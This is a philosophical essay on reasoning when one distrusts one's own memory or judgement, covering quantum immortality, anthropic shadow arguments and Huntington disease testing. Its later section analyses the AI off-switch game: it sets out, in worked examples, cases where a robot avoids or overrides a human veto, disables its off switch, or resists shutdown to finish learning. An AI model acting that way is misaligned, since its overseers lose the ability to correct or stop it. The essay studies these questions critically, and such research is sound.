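Another assumption is that conditionalization still works when you doubt your own memory. Elga's draft describes a traveller who tosses a fair coin to choose between two routes, A and B, to the city of Shangri-La. Anyone who takes route A has that memory replaced with a false memory of taking route B when they enter the city. The traveller takes route B and is certain of it until she enters. Once inside, she knows that she would remember route B whichever way she had come, so many philosophers think her credence that she took it should fall to 50 percent. Conditionalization can't produce this change, because it never lowers a credence of 1. Elga proposes that she set aside the content of her memory and treat the fact that she *seems* to remember route B as her evidence. This is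 the same move he makes with the pill label, but it goes beyond the standard rule.

The conclusion also depends on the credences you start with. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the problem comes from a lack of suitable starting assumptions. Without any, you would have to conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain, even in a universe that contains none. With a suitable general-purpose set, even observers who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will regard themselves as ordinary and make ordinary predictions. On this view, we shouldn't reject a cosmological theory because it predicts Boltzmann brains. But a committed sceptic won't grant those starting assumptions, and Elga's method can't force her to accept them.

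Finally, you have to be able to do the calculation. Labelscramble affects only your reading of labels, so you can still reason about it. Pittard makes a similar point about dreams and deceptive simulations, many of which would corrupt your senses and memory but leave your reasoning intact. A hypothesis that implies you can't reason at all is harder to handle, because you would have to assess it using the ability it calls into question. Evidence about how well you are reasoning, called higher-order evidence, raises a milder form of the same difficulty.

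For hypotheses that leave your reasoning intact, these assumptions are reasonable enough to make Carroll's policy unnecessary. You can consider such a hypothesis and will usually give it a low credence. That it undermines its own support isn't enough reason to refuse to think about it. Someone who wants to avoid it needs another reason, such as a high enough risk of reasoning badly about it.

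## Reasoning about one's own survival

A person can often assess the possibility that her senses or memory deceive her, as long as her reasoning still works. Hypotheses about her own death are hard to reason about, partly because she has a large stake in the answer. She also can never observe that she has died, so whatever she believes about a danger, she will only remember surviving it. Because of this survivor selection, she can't learn from her own fatal mistakes.

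Two well-known arguments from survivor selection lead to opposite conclusions. According to the idea of quantum immortality, people should always expect to survive, while the anthropic shadow argument implies that survivors should conclude their past was more dangerous than it looks.

### Quantum immortality

Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the results of a measurement. On the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible result happens, each in its own branch of the universe. The observer branches too, and each of her successors sees a different result. Each branch has a weight that matches the ordinary probability of its result.

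Quantum immortality is the claim that, in such a universe, you should expect to experience survival, because you will have no experiences in the branches where you die. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, argues for this with an imaginary gun that measures a particle at each pull of the trigger, then fires half the time and only clicks the other half. A physicist listens from a safe distance and hears a random mixture of shots and clicks. Then she stands in front of the gun while her assistant pulls the trigger ten more times. If each measurement has a single result, she will almost certainly die. But if many-worlds is true, Tegmark argues, she is certain to hear ten clicks. She could then reject the single-result theories with 99.9 percent confidence, because under them her chance of surviving was only 1 in 1,024. Tegmark adds that in almost all the branches, the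 assistant sees that he has killed her.

Everett thought his many-worlds theory guaranteed him immortality, according to a biography quoted in *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023). Most recent writers reject the idea, including most who accept many-worlds. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, calls it a dangerous mistake about probability. He says many physicists have avoided writing about it, either because it sounds too crazy or because they fear that even criticism would spread it. They have some reason to worry, because people who act on this mistake could die before they can correct it.

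In a 2004 article, the philosopher David Lewis took the idea of quantum immortality seriously and found it terrifying. Most dangers can injure as well as kill, so a person who survives one after another should expect to end up badly hurt. manveersahota, in *Quantum Immortatlity*, similarly argues that if you are shot, you are maimed in most of the branches where you live. Suppose each danger gives a person a 50 percent chance of escaping unhurt, a 49 percent chance of dying and a 1 percent chance of surviving with a permanent injury. Only one survivor in 51 is injured the first time, but by the 35th time, half of the survivors have an injury. Lewis's warning removes most of quantum immortality's appeal, though it doesn't show that the idea is false.

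#### Whether surviving would be evidence

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (O'Brien, 2025) separates the claim that surviving Tegmark's gun would confirm many-worlds from the claim that someone about to face it should expect to survive. The philosopher David Papineau rejects both. If many-worlds is true, he says, someone was bound to survive, but that didn't make the survivor any more likely to be *you*.

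Suppose the physicist starts with a credence of 1/2 in many-worlds. If she was certain to survive under that theory and had a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving otherwise, ten clicks should raise her credence to 99.9 percent. If her chance of surviving was 1 in 1,024 either way, her credence should stay at 1/2.

Her assistant's position supports Papineau. When she survives, he has seen the same ten clicks she has. For him, they were equally unlikely on either theory, so they give him no reason to change his mind. She doesn't seem to know anything he doesn't. O'Brien would answer that the assistant could have found himself in a branch where she died, whereas she couldn't.

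O'Brien accepts that Papineau's position is defensible but argues that it has two drawbacks for people who like many-worlds for its simplicity. One concerns personal identity. Many of them follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and that no further fact makes one successor the real you. On this view, the physicist who thinks "I am the survivor" learns only that the survivor is the survivor. She could learn more only if she had been a particular person all along, already destined for one branch. David Lewis had an account of this kind, but Sean Carroll, the physicist who would set aside theories full of Boltzmann brains, rejects such hidden identities.

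The other difficulty with accepting Papineau's argument concerns physics. Some physicists explain why the constants of nature permit life by supposing that there are many universes with different constants, and that we could only find ourselves in one that permits life. The philosopher Roger White objects that other universes don't make it any likelier that *this* one would permit life. O'Brien points out that Papineau's argument has the same form as White's, so it is hard to accept one and reject the other. Yet Papineau, Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace have all said they find this kind of many-universe explanation viable.

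#### Whether to expect survival

Carroll argues that the prospect of sudden death is bad in itself, and that the branches where you die are as real as the others. Someone else's survival doesn't help the people who die, since survivors and those who die become different people once the branches separate. Papineau adds that it is a mistake to apply the survivor's certainty that she survived to the time before the experiment, when survival has a weight of only one half for each pull.

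O'Brien replies that "What should I expect?" can mean two things. It can mean "What will happen?", in which case the ordinary probabilities give the answer. It can also mean "What will my successors experience, given that I have some?", in which case branches without successors are irrelevant. O'Brien argues that critics who insist a rational person must care about every branch need either Lewis's account of identity or an extra rule about what it is rational to value. Wallace, who derived the ordinary probabilities from rules of rational choice, admits that he has no decisive argument against quantum immortality.

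To break the tie, O'Brien imagines a world that has relied on a new kind of fusion reactor for twenty years. Physicists then find that the reactors should constantly be setting off a change in empty space that kills everyone instantly. People conclude that they are alive only because many-worlds is true. O'Brien expects that they would eventually stop being afraid, and that this makes quantum immortality the easier view to live with. That is believable, but the story covers only the branches where people survive to get used to the danger.

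The dispute also matters less in practice than it seems to. O'Brien applies quantum immortality only to the value people get from their own experiences. After ten pulls of Tegmark's trigger, the physicist is dead and her family is grieving in branches with 99.9 percent of the total weight. Even if she accepts O'Brien's view, caring about her family would give her a strong reason not to pull the trigger.

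### Guessing a digit of pi

A puzzle in Miller and Turchin's *Quantum Immortality* shows more clearly what goes wrong when people adopt a survivor's opinion before they have survived. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of pi, which you don't know. During the night, someone flips seven coins. You die in your sleep unless your guess was right (a 10 percent chance) or all seven coins landed heads (a 1 in 128 chance).

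Imagine 1,280 people in this position:

| | All seven coins land heads | At least one lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 survives | 127 survive |
| Wrong guess | 9 survive | 1,143 die |

Of the 137 survivors, 128 guessed right. So if you wake up, you should be about 93 percent confident that you guessed right, whether or not many-worlds is true. This is ordinary conditionalization on your survival, which was certain if you guessed right and very unlikely if you guessed wrong.

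A believer in quantum immortality is sure that she will wake up, and she knows that she will then be 93 percent confident in her guess. So it seems she should be 93 percent confident before she falls asleep, as if her guesses about mathematics were nearly always right.

But the 93 percent depends on her survival being unlikely if she guessed wrong. If she is certain to survive either way, she learns nothing about her guess by surviving. She should expect the coins to save her, and she should still be only 10 percent confident in her guess when she wakes. Miller and Turchin consider an argument much like this one but think it makes probabilities depend in strange ways on how a person came to have copies. In the journal version, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that anyone who believes both in quantum immortality and in a probable catastrophe must reject simple Bayesian reasoning or go beyond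 it.

The puzzle arises only if she believes she is certain to survive. Reflection requires her to be 93 percent confident now that her guess is right *on the supposition* that she will later be 93 percent confident. Here, that means supposing that she will wake up, which has only about a 10.7 percent chance. If she doesn't wake up, she has no later credence, and her guess was wrong. Including those cases brings her present credence back to 10 percent.

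Two bets show the difference. Suppose she can buy a $50 ticket that pays her sister $100 if the guess is right, whether or not she wakes up. The ticket is worth $10, so she should expect to lose $40. Now suppose the seller will refund the $50 to her sister if she dies. She gains $50 in the 10 percent of cases where she is right, and loses $50 only in the 0.7 percent where she is wrong and the coins save her. On average, she gains $4.65. She can sensibly plan for futures in which she is alive without thinking they are likely.

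Miller and Turchin consider a similar choice for people who think AI will probably kill everyone. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she is wrong about the danger, and a 1 in 128 chance that humanity survives by luck if she is right. She can spend her savings only if she survives, so it makes sense to invest mainly for a world in which the danger was never serious. But she should still be 90 percent confident that the danger is serious, and use that figure when deciding how hard to work on preventing it.

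### The anthropic shadow

People who accept the anthropic shadow argument think survivors tend to underestimate the dangers they have faced. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* criticises a simple version of the argument. In that version, humanity getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war isn't evidence of anything, because you would have been born in a world where humanity survived even if it had destroyed itself in 99 percent of possible worlds.

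But surviving can be evidence even though you couldn't have observed the alternative. *against anthropic shadow* gives the example of Russian roulette. Suppose you choose at random between two six-chambered revolvers, one loaded with a single bullet and the other with five. If you pull the trigger once and survive, your credence that you have the safer gun should rise from 50 to 83 percent. Similarly, humanity had a 64 percent chance of surviving 45 years of Cold War if the risk of destroying itself was 1 percent a year, and a 10 percent chance if it was 5 percent a year. Its survival therefore favours the lower figure by about six to one.

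Researchers have also made a more careful case for the anthropic shadow. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) contains an early model of it, and Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named the effect in 2010. In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Histories with few eruptions are more likely to leave survivors, so survivors will typically find that the volcano erupted in only about one period in 11, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

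Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation but denies that survivors should multiply what they observe by 5.5. They don't know the true chance and have to work it out from the record, and their survival is part of that record. Suppose they look back on 11 periods and find one eruption. The table compares the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11:

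| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 10% | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The argument for a correction uses only the middle row. Thomas compares this to ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a medical test. When the survivors use all their evidence, the effect of survivor selection cancels out. The last row favours 1/11 by exactly as much as one head in 11 tosses would favour a coin with a 1-in-11 chance of heads over a fair one.

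The existence of human beings today is evidence that eruptions have been rare, even though a survivor could never have found a fatal eruption in her past. She is like someone who fishes with a wide-holed net and could never have caught a small fish. Thomas says it matters how she came to have the net. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, its wide holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish, and human existence is evidence about eruptions in the same way.

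He also imagines Jill, a Martian who is in no danger from the volcano and studies the Earth's history from a distance. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out humanity, so she has no reason to apply a correction. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything she does about the eruptions. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is evidence about volcanoes. So they should come to the same conclusion.

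Thomas assumes that Jill should match her credences to the known chances as usual, even though those chances affect how many people will ever exist. Some philosophers who study how to reason about which observer you are would disagree. But their objection applies to Jill as much as to Jack, so it doesn't support a special correction for survivors.

The same mistake appears in research on the natural risk of human extinction. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million if the annual risk were 7 in 100,000, but 99.8 percent if the risk were 1 in 100 million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall worried that this evidence might be misleading, because a species may take a long time to become able to study its own past. Thomas replies that surviving long enough to study it is evidence that the risk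 is low. This is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but it is weak evidence about technologies that have existed for only a few decades.

Survivor selection misleads people when someone has chosen a sample because its members survived. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who finds ten people aged 100 and observes that none has had a fatal heart attack, which tells him almost nothing about their diet. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and they had all lived to 100, he would have learned a lot. A climber's own survival is like the second case, because she was following her career before she knew how it would turn out. But if she asks twenty living climbers how they have fared, all twenty will have survived, however dangerous climbing is.

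#### Why a planner would reject the correction

The correction is also reflectively inconsistent, meaning that a person who decided in advance how to reason later would choose not to use it. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 50 percent chance of killing its user with each use, and someone survives seven uses. If her survival were not evidence about the machine, she should still think that the next use has a 25 percent chance of killing her. If she conditionalizes on her survival, the chance is 1 in 258, or about 0.4 percent.

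Before the eighth use, she can pay $100 for insurance that will give her daughter $1,000 if the machine kills her that time. She puts the chance of that at 25 percent, so the policy looks worth $250 and she buys it. A group of 256 people making plans before their first use of such a machine would decide differently. Half of their machines are harmless, and of the 128 people with deadly ones, only one, on average, would survive seven uses. If everyone still alive then bought the insurance, 129 people would spend a total of $12,900, and their children would receive an average total of $500. Each of the 256 would therefore tell her future self not to buy.

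This argument accounts for the dead, because the payments go to the daughters. But it requires someone who exists before the danger starts and can make plans, and nobody alive today could have planned for the asteroids of the distant past. Those cases depend more on Thomas's argument.

### Leaving out the futures in which you die

A person who weighs up only the futures she survives will make worse decisions than someone who weighs up all of them. Suppose a woman has a 20 percent chance of having an illness that is always fatal without treatment. Treatment works nine times in ten, and its side effects lower the value of her remaining life from 100 to 95, whether or not she is ill. A free test would show for certain whether she has the illness. If death counts as 0, her options are:

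| Policy | Chance of surviving | Average value over all futures | Average value over futures she survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no treatment | 80% | 80 | 100 |
| Treatment without a test | 98% | 93.1 | 95 |
| Test, then treatment if she is ill | 98% | 97.1 | 99.1 |

She should take the test. If she considers only the futures she survives, she will refuse both the test and the treatment, because everyone who survives without them is in perfect health. Refusing both loses 17.1. By the same reasoning, she would accept a dollar to play Russian roulette with five bullets in six chambers, since she is a dollar richer in every future she counts. If her life is worth 100, she would lose 83 on average.

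Someone who refuses to think about the illness at all may lose just as much, depending on her habits. If she normally stays away from doctors, she loses 17.1. If she normally accepts whatever treatment her doctor offers, she loses only 4, from side effects she could usually have avoided. Unlike the woman who counts only the futures she survives, she has no reason to seek out danger.

### People at risk of Huntington disease

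People at risk of Huntington disease can choose whether to learn about their own deaths. The disease is an incurable hereditary disorder that gradually damages movement, thinking and mood. It usually appears in middle age and leads to death about twenty years later. A child of someone with the disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the gene that causes it, and everyone who has the gene will eventually develop the disease. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show whether a person has the gene.

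Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk for Huntington's disease and hadn't taken the genetic test when they joined the study. Over about ten years, researchers asked them roughly every nine months how likely they thought they were to have the gene, and examined them for early signs of the disease. The examiners didn't share their findings with the participants.

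Only about 7 percent took the test during the study, and about 5 percent did so before showing any signs. People were more likely to take it as their symptoms increased, but those who didn't take it remained very optimistic. Among untested people whose signs made the examiner at least 99 percent certain they had the disease, the average estimate of their own chance of having the gene was 52 percent, and 11 percent said they had no chance.

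The untested also planned their lives as if they were healthy. People who were certain they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who were certain they didn't. They were also more likely to divorce, conceive a child, make major changes to their finances or change their leisure activities. On all of these measures, people who were uncertain behaved much like those who knew they didn't have the gene. This was largely true even of people whose symptoms implied a risk of over 90 percent, although a few of them may have retired earlier. The result for pregnancy rests on very few cases. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012) found that people with a shorter life expectancy complete less education and job training, so knowing about the gene could affect young people's plans too.

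Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people enjoy looking forward to good health. Someone who doesn't take the test can believe she is healthy, but then has to plan as if she were. Suppose a healthy life with suitable plans is worth 1, and the wrong plans reduce a life's value by 0.4. Someone with a 50 percent risk who plans for good health then loses 0.2 on average. The test would prevent that loss, but if believing she is healthy is worth 0.3 to her, it would also take away half of that on average, or 0.15. So the test is worth 0.05 to her, and a little inconvenience might be enough to put her off. If the belief were worth more than 0.4, she would be better off without the test even if it were free and effortless. This doesn't conflict with Good's theorem, which doesn't cover information that is painful to have.

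The participants' reasons fit this explanation. When they joined the study, 60 percent said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason for not taking the test. Far fewer said the same about the financial cost (20 percent) or the time it took (8 percent). Testing was only slightly more common in Canada, where people had less reason to worry about losing their insurance.

Later studies report similar findings. According to *Huntington's disease*, a guide for general physicians, under 20 percent of people at risk ask for the test, mainly because no treatment can change the course of the disease. *1993–2014*, a study at a clinic in Genoa, found that the main reason against testing among 120 applicants was the difficulty of accepting a positive result. In a Slovak survey, *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington’s Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, people at risk feared stigma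 and knowledge they could never undo. Researchers know less about people who never visit a clinic. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* notes that studies of well-being have largely ignored them.

This looks like fear of bad news rather than fear of reasoning badly. The test leaves little to reason about, since a positive result means the person will develop the disease. The Huntington studies show that people avoid hypotheses about their own survival and that their plans can suffer for it, but not that they avoid them because they distrust their own thinking.

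People at risk of Huntington's disease sometimes reason badly about it. *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease* reports interviews with people who had taken the test. Nine had worried that ordinary slips, such as dropping their keys, were symptoms. Some thought that a relative's good result made one less likely for them, although each child of an affected parent has a separate 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation. Five had trouble believing their good results. Most of these mistakes came from trying to work out the answer without the test. So someone who declines the test because she distrusts her reasoning may keep reasoning about the same question with worse evidence.

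## A machine deciding whether to listen to the person who can switch it off

Someone who doubts her own reasoning can let another person overrule her. AI safety researchers have studied when a machine would allow this, because a machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason not to. A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it's switched off, so it is more likely to succeed if nobody can switch it off, even if survival isn't one of its goals.

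### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what she wants. It is considering an action that is worth U to her. It can act without asking, do nothing, or propose the action and let her veto it, which amounts to switching the robot off. The robot and the person share these payoffs:

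| Robot's move | If she would allow the action | If she would veto it |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The person knows U. If she is rational, she allows the action when U is at least 0 and vetoes it otherwise. The theorem is that the robot then never expects to lose by deferring, meaning that it proposes the action and accepts her decision. If it thinks that U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives. Its advantage over doing nothing is

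P(U > 0) × E(U | U > 0),

where E stands for the average value, because she lets the good actions through. Its advantage over acting without asking is

P(U < 0) × E(−U | U < 0),

because she stops the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that she will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. A booking she rejects is worth 0, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

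Neth adds a case in which Rob is more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, even though he is 90 percent sure that Alice would approve, but the gain from asking is now only 0.5.

Both results assume that Alice never vetoes a booking she would have liked. In general, deferring is better than acting only if her vetoes prevent more harm than good. If Rob were certain that she would like the hotel, her veto could prevent no harm, and any chance that she would veto it by mistake would be a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and an unreliable passenger, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

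They also work out the incentive to defer when the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s measures how strongly the person's approval depends on U, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty about U favours deferring to her, but only if her decisions tend to track U.

A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants will defer readily but make worse choices, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also cites a result by Milli and colleagues that a robot with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her orders.

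### When Rob might mishear Alice

Even if Alice knows what she wants, her answer may mislead Rob. The line may be noisy, or she may be lying, perhaps to herself. Suppose that Rob hears the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever answer is right, and always does what it hears. In the second hotel case, deferring is worth 40.5 if Rob hears correctly. If it hears wrongly, it skips every booking she would have liked and makes every booking she would have disliked, which is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. So deferring is worth

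(1 − ε) × 40.5 − ε × 0.5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 when ε is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. Neth points out that however small the chance of error, acting will be better if Rob is confident enough. The last row of the table adds such a case:

| Rob's range for the booking's utility | Book without asking | Defer, with no errors | Acting is better if the error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
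| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | about 0.01% |

This is the same kind of threshold as in Ann's coin problems. If Rob asks in the middle row, it gains 0.5 when it hears correctly and loses 40.5 when it doesn't.

Rob could instead listen to Alice and then decide for itself. If it is certain to conditionalize, Good's theorem applies and listening can't make it worse off on average. But at an error rate of 2 percent, hearing "no" lowers Rob's credence that she would like the hotel from 90 percent to about 15.5 percent. Booking is then still worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8, so Rob books anyway. Alice may therefore be unable to stop Rob even if it is willing to listen.

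Neth accepts that booking can be reasonable for Rob if its starting beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to make the robot safe even though nobody can write down exactly what people want, and giving the robot the right starting beliefs about what they want is presumably just as hard. If Alice would in fact lose 40 by staying at the hotel, a Rob that has ruled out anything below −10 will underestimate how much she would lose, even after she says no. The mistake would matter more if Rob were considering something irreversible, such as a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

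Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about serious cases. A person who asks a machine to stop gives it evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if she can say how worried she is. Many machines would then prefer to stop. The hotel example supports this if people rarely send strong warnings by mistake. Suppose Alice gives an emphatic "no" half the time when she would dislike the hotel and only once in 1,000 times when she would like it. After an emphatic "no", Rob's credence that she would like it falls to under 2 percent, and booking is worth about −4.

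Neth shows that deference isn't guaranteed, and Thorstad gives a reason to expect it often when the stakes are high. But Thorstad's argument holds only if the machine cares about human preferences and treats an emphatic request as reliable. He thinks people who expect machines to resist shutdown even in such cases need to defend the assumption that the machines will be badly confused about what people want, or indifferent to it.

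### When Rob doubts its own updating

In Neth's other argument, the robot Rob hears perfectly well but isn't certain that it will respond properly. He thinks advanced machines should have this doubt because they are physical systems that can malfunction, and because exact conditionalization can require so much computation that they will at best approximate it. Rob would then be a modest reasoner, for whom free information can have negative value.

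Suppose Rob hears Alice correctly and then decides for itself, but has a probability δ of drawing the opposite conclusion from her answer. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41δ, the same as if Rob had misheard her with that probability, so Rob should book without asking if δ is above about 1.2 percent.

Alice could remove this worry by having her veto take effect automatically. Rob's later conclusions would then make no difference, much as a device that placed Ann's bets would protect her from overreacting. But an automatic veto would also take effect when Alice's signal is wrong. Rob therefore has a reason to avoid an automatic veto because it doubts her signal, as well as a reason to avoid advice because it doubts its own updating.

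A robot that reasons only approximately may still defer to people in practice. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns what a person wants from examples of her choices, such as between risottos made with different amounts of butter. They find that the robot will always defer to her if she is perfectly rational and it is uncertain of her preferences. If she sometimes chooses wrongly, it will defer only if it is uncertain, and may not defer even then.

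They then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 of a person's imperfect choices and chose whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that settled on a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, but robots that kept track of their uncertainty did. Three methods of approximating the correct calculation, some cruder than others, led to similar decisions. This is encouraging, but Neth's robot is reluctant to listen because it takes its own possible mistakes into account, and these robots didn't. Neth's argument also requires only that the robot would refuse to learn in some decisions, so good average results don't refute it.

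Benavoli and colleagues also show that asking is worthwhile only if it reduces utility very little. If it reduces utility at all, a robot certain of the person's preferences never defers, even when she is perfectly rational. In the second hotel case, if the question lowered Alice's utility by 1 unit, that loss would outweigh the 0.5 that Rob gains by asking.

People can also seem less rational than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three authors, considers a person who has to choose between options she can't compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can always rank her options will mistake this for error, which weakens its reason to defer to her.

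### When Alice and Rob know different things

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the robot may have reason to avoid a person's veto even when that person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

In their main example, an assistant has some code that would delete files for a user. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

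| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user vetoes the code on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2 on average, so the average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. The improvement comes entirely from legacy code on version 1.0, which works but which the user would have vetoed because it might have been modern.

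If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she would know everything relevant, and always deferring would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that whichever side knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision alone. But giving the person more information without fully informing her can make the machine defer less. So can giving the machine less information, or letting it send her one more kind of message.

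A variant of the example shows how. There are now three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, on which one of the two types of code is worth 1, −2 and 3. When the user sees only the first digit of the version number, she vetoes everything on 1.0 and 1.1, and the assistant always asks. When she sees the whole number, she allows code on 1.1 because the other type works well there. Allowing the first type on 1.1 is a mistake, so the assistant now runs that type without asking.

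Garber and colleagues warn that avoiding the veto may harm the user even though it raises the payoff she shares with the assistant, because that payoff may leave out some of what she cares about. They don't know how often such cases arise outside their model, which covers a single decision and assumes that asking the user doesn't lower the payoff.

### When Rob has nothing left to learn

If Rob defers in order to learn what Alice wants, it may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Suppose that in the first hotel case it could read her diary and find out exactly how much she would like the hotel. Booking only when she would like it is worth 18, the same as deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice. If there is a 1 percent chance that her answer will be wrong, deferring is worth only 17.74. Rob would then do better to disable the switch, read the diary and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell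 and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants.

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the same problem. Yudkowsky argues that a robot stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if still uncertain. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and then act. If its method of learning is faulty, it will act on the wrong preferences, and nobody will be able to correct the method.

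Russell replies that a robot should never become certain of something badly wrong unless its designers gave the truth zero probability at the start. Until it is certain what the person will decide, it has a reason to ask. He adds that a robot whose final view of human preferences was only slightly wrong could still do far better for people than they could do alone. Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from what they want.

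Alexander thinks the main question is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that it can't correct. Russell's defence works if the designers have included the truth among the possibilities the robot considers. But an off switch is most needed when the designers have made a mistake, and a robot that gives the truth zero probability can't learn it from Alice's veto or her diary. Yudkowsky has the better argument on the narrower question of whether uncertainty guarantees that people can correct such a mistake.

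### How self-distrust can discourage correction

Rob is more willing to ask Alice when it is unsure about the booking, but less willing when it is unsure whether it will understand her answer. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of misunderstanding her. If Rob thinks the booking's utility lies between −40 and 60, it should still ask, because asking is worth 15.4 and booking is worth 10. If the range is −10 to 90 and the chance of error is the same, it should book, because asking is worth 36.4 and booking is worth 40.

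Distrusting its own reasoning therefore makes an agent more open to correction when the distrust covers its present plan, but can make it less open when the distrust covers only its later thinking. Salamon's believer is in the second position. He is sure of his faith but not of his reasoning, so the more he distrusts his reasoning, the more reason he sees to ignore anyone who might correct him.

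## Stating what it means to trust one's later conclusions

Salamon's believer expects that questioning his faith would leave him with opinions he shouldn't hold. If he trusted his later conclusions, he would expect them to improve on his present ones. The best-known attempt to state this kind of trust exactly is Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 and which Skyrms's condition M resembles:

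Pr(A | my later credence in A will be r) = r

Someone who satisfies Reflection has a present credence equal to the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up 80 percent or 40 percent confident of a claim, she should be 60 percent confident of it now.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss even though each bet seems fair to the person who makes it. Suppose you are going to play darts at a party, and you think there is a 50 percent chance that you will get drunk first. If you do, you will become 90 percent confident of winning. On that supposition, you now think your chance of winning is only 30 percent. A bookmaker can offer you three deals:

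- Before the party, you sell him a ticket for 30 cents that pays him $1 if you win. If you stay sober, the sale is off.
- You bet 30 cents, at even odds, that you will get drunk.
- If you get drunk, you buy the ticket back for 90 cents.

If you get drunk, you lose 60 cents on the ticket and win 30 cents on the bet. If you stay sober, you lose 30 cents on the bet. You are 30 cents worse off either way.

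### When following Reflection is foolish

To satisfy Reflection, you would now have to be 90 percent confident of winning, on the supposition that you will get drunk and feel sure of yourself. That is a bad reason for confidence, and it could be dangerous. If you were sure that you would have ten drinks tonight and then feel certain that you could drive safely, Reflection would require you to be certain of it already.

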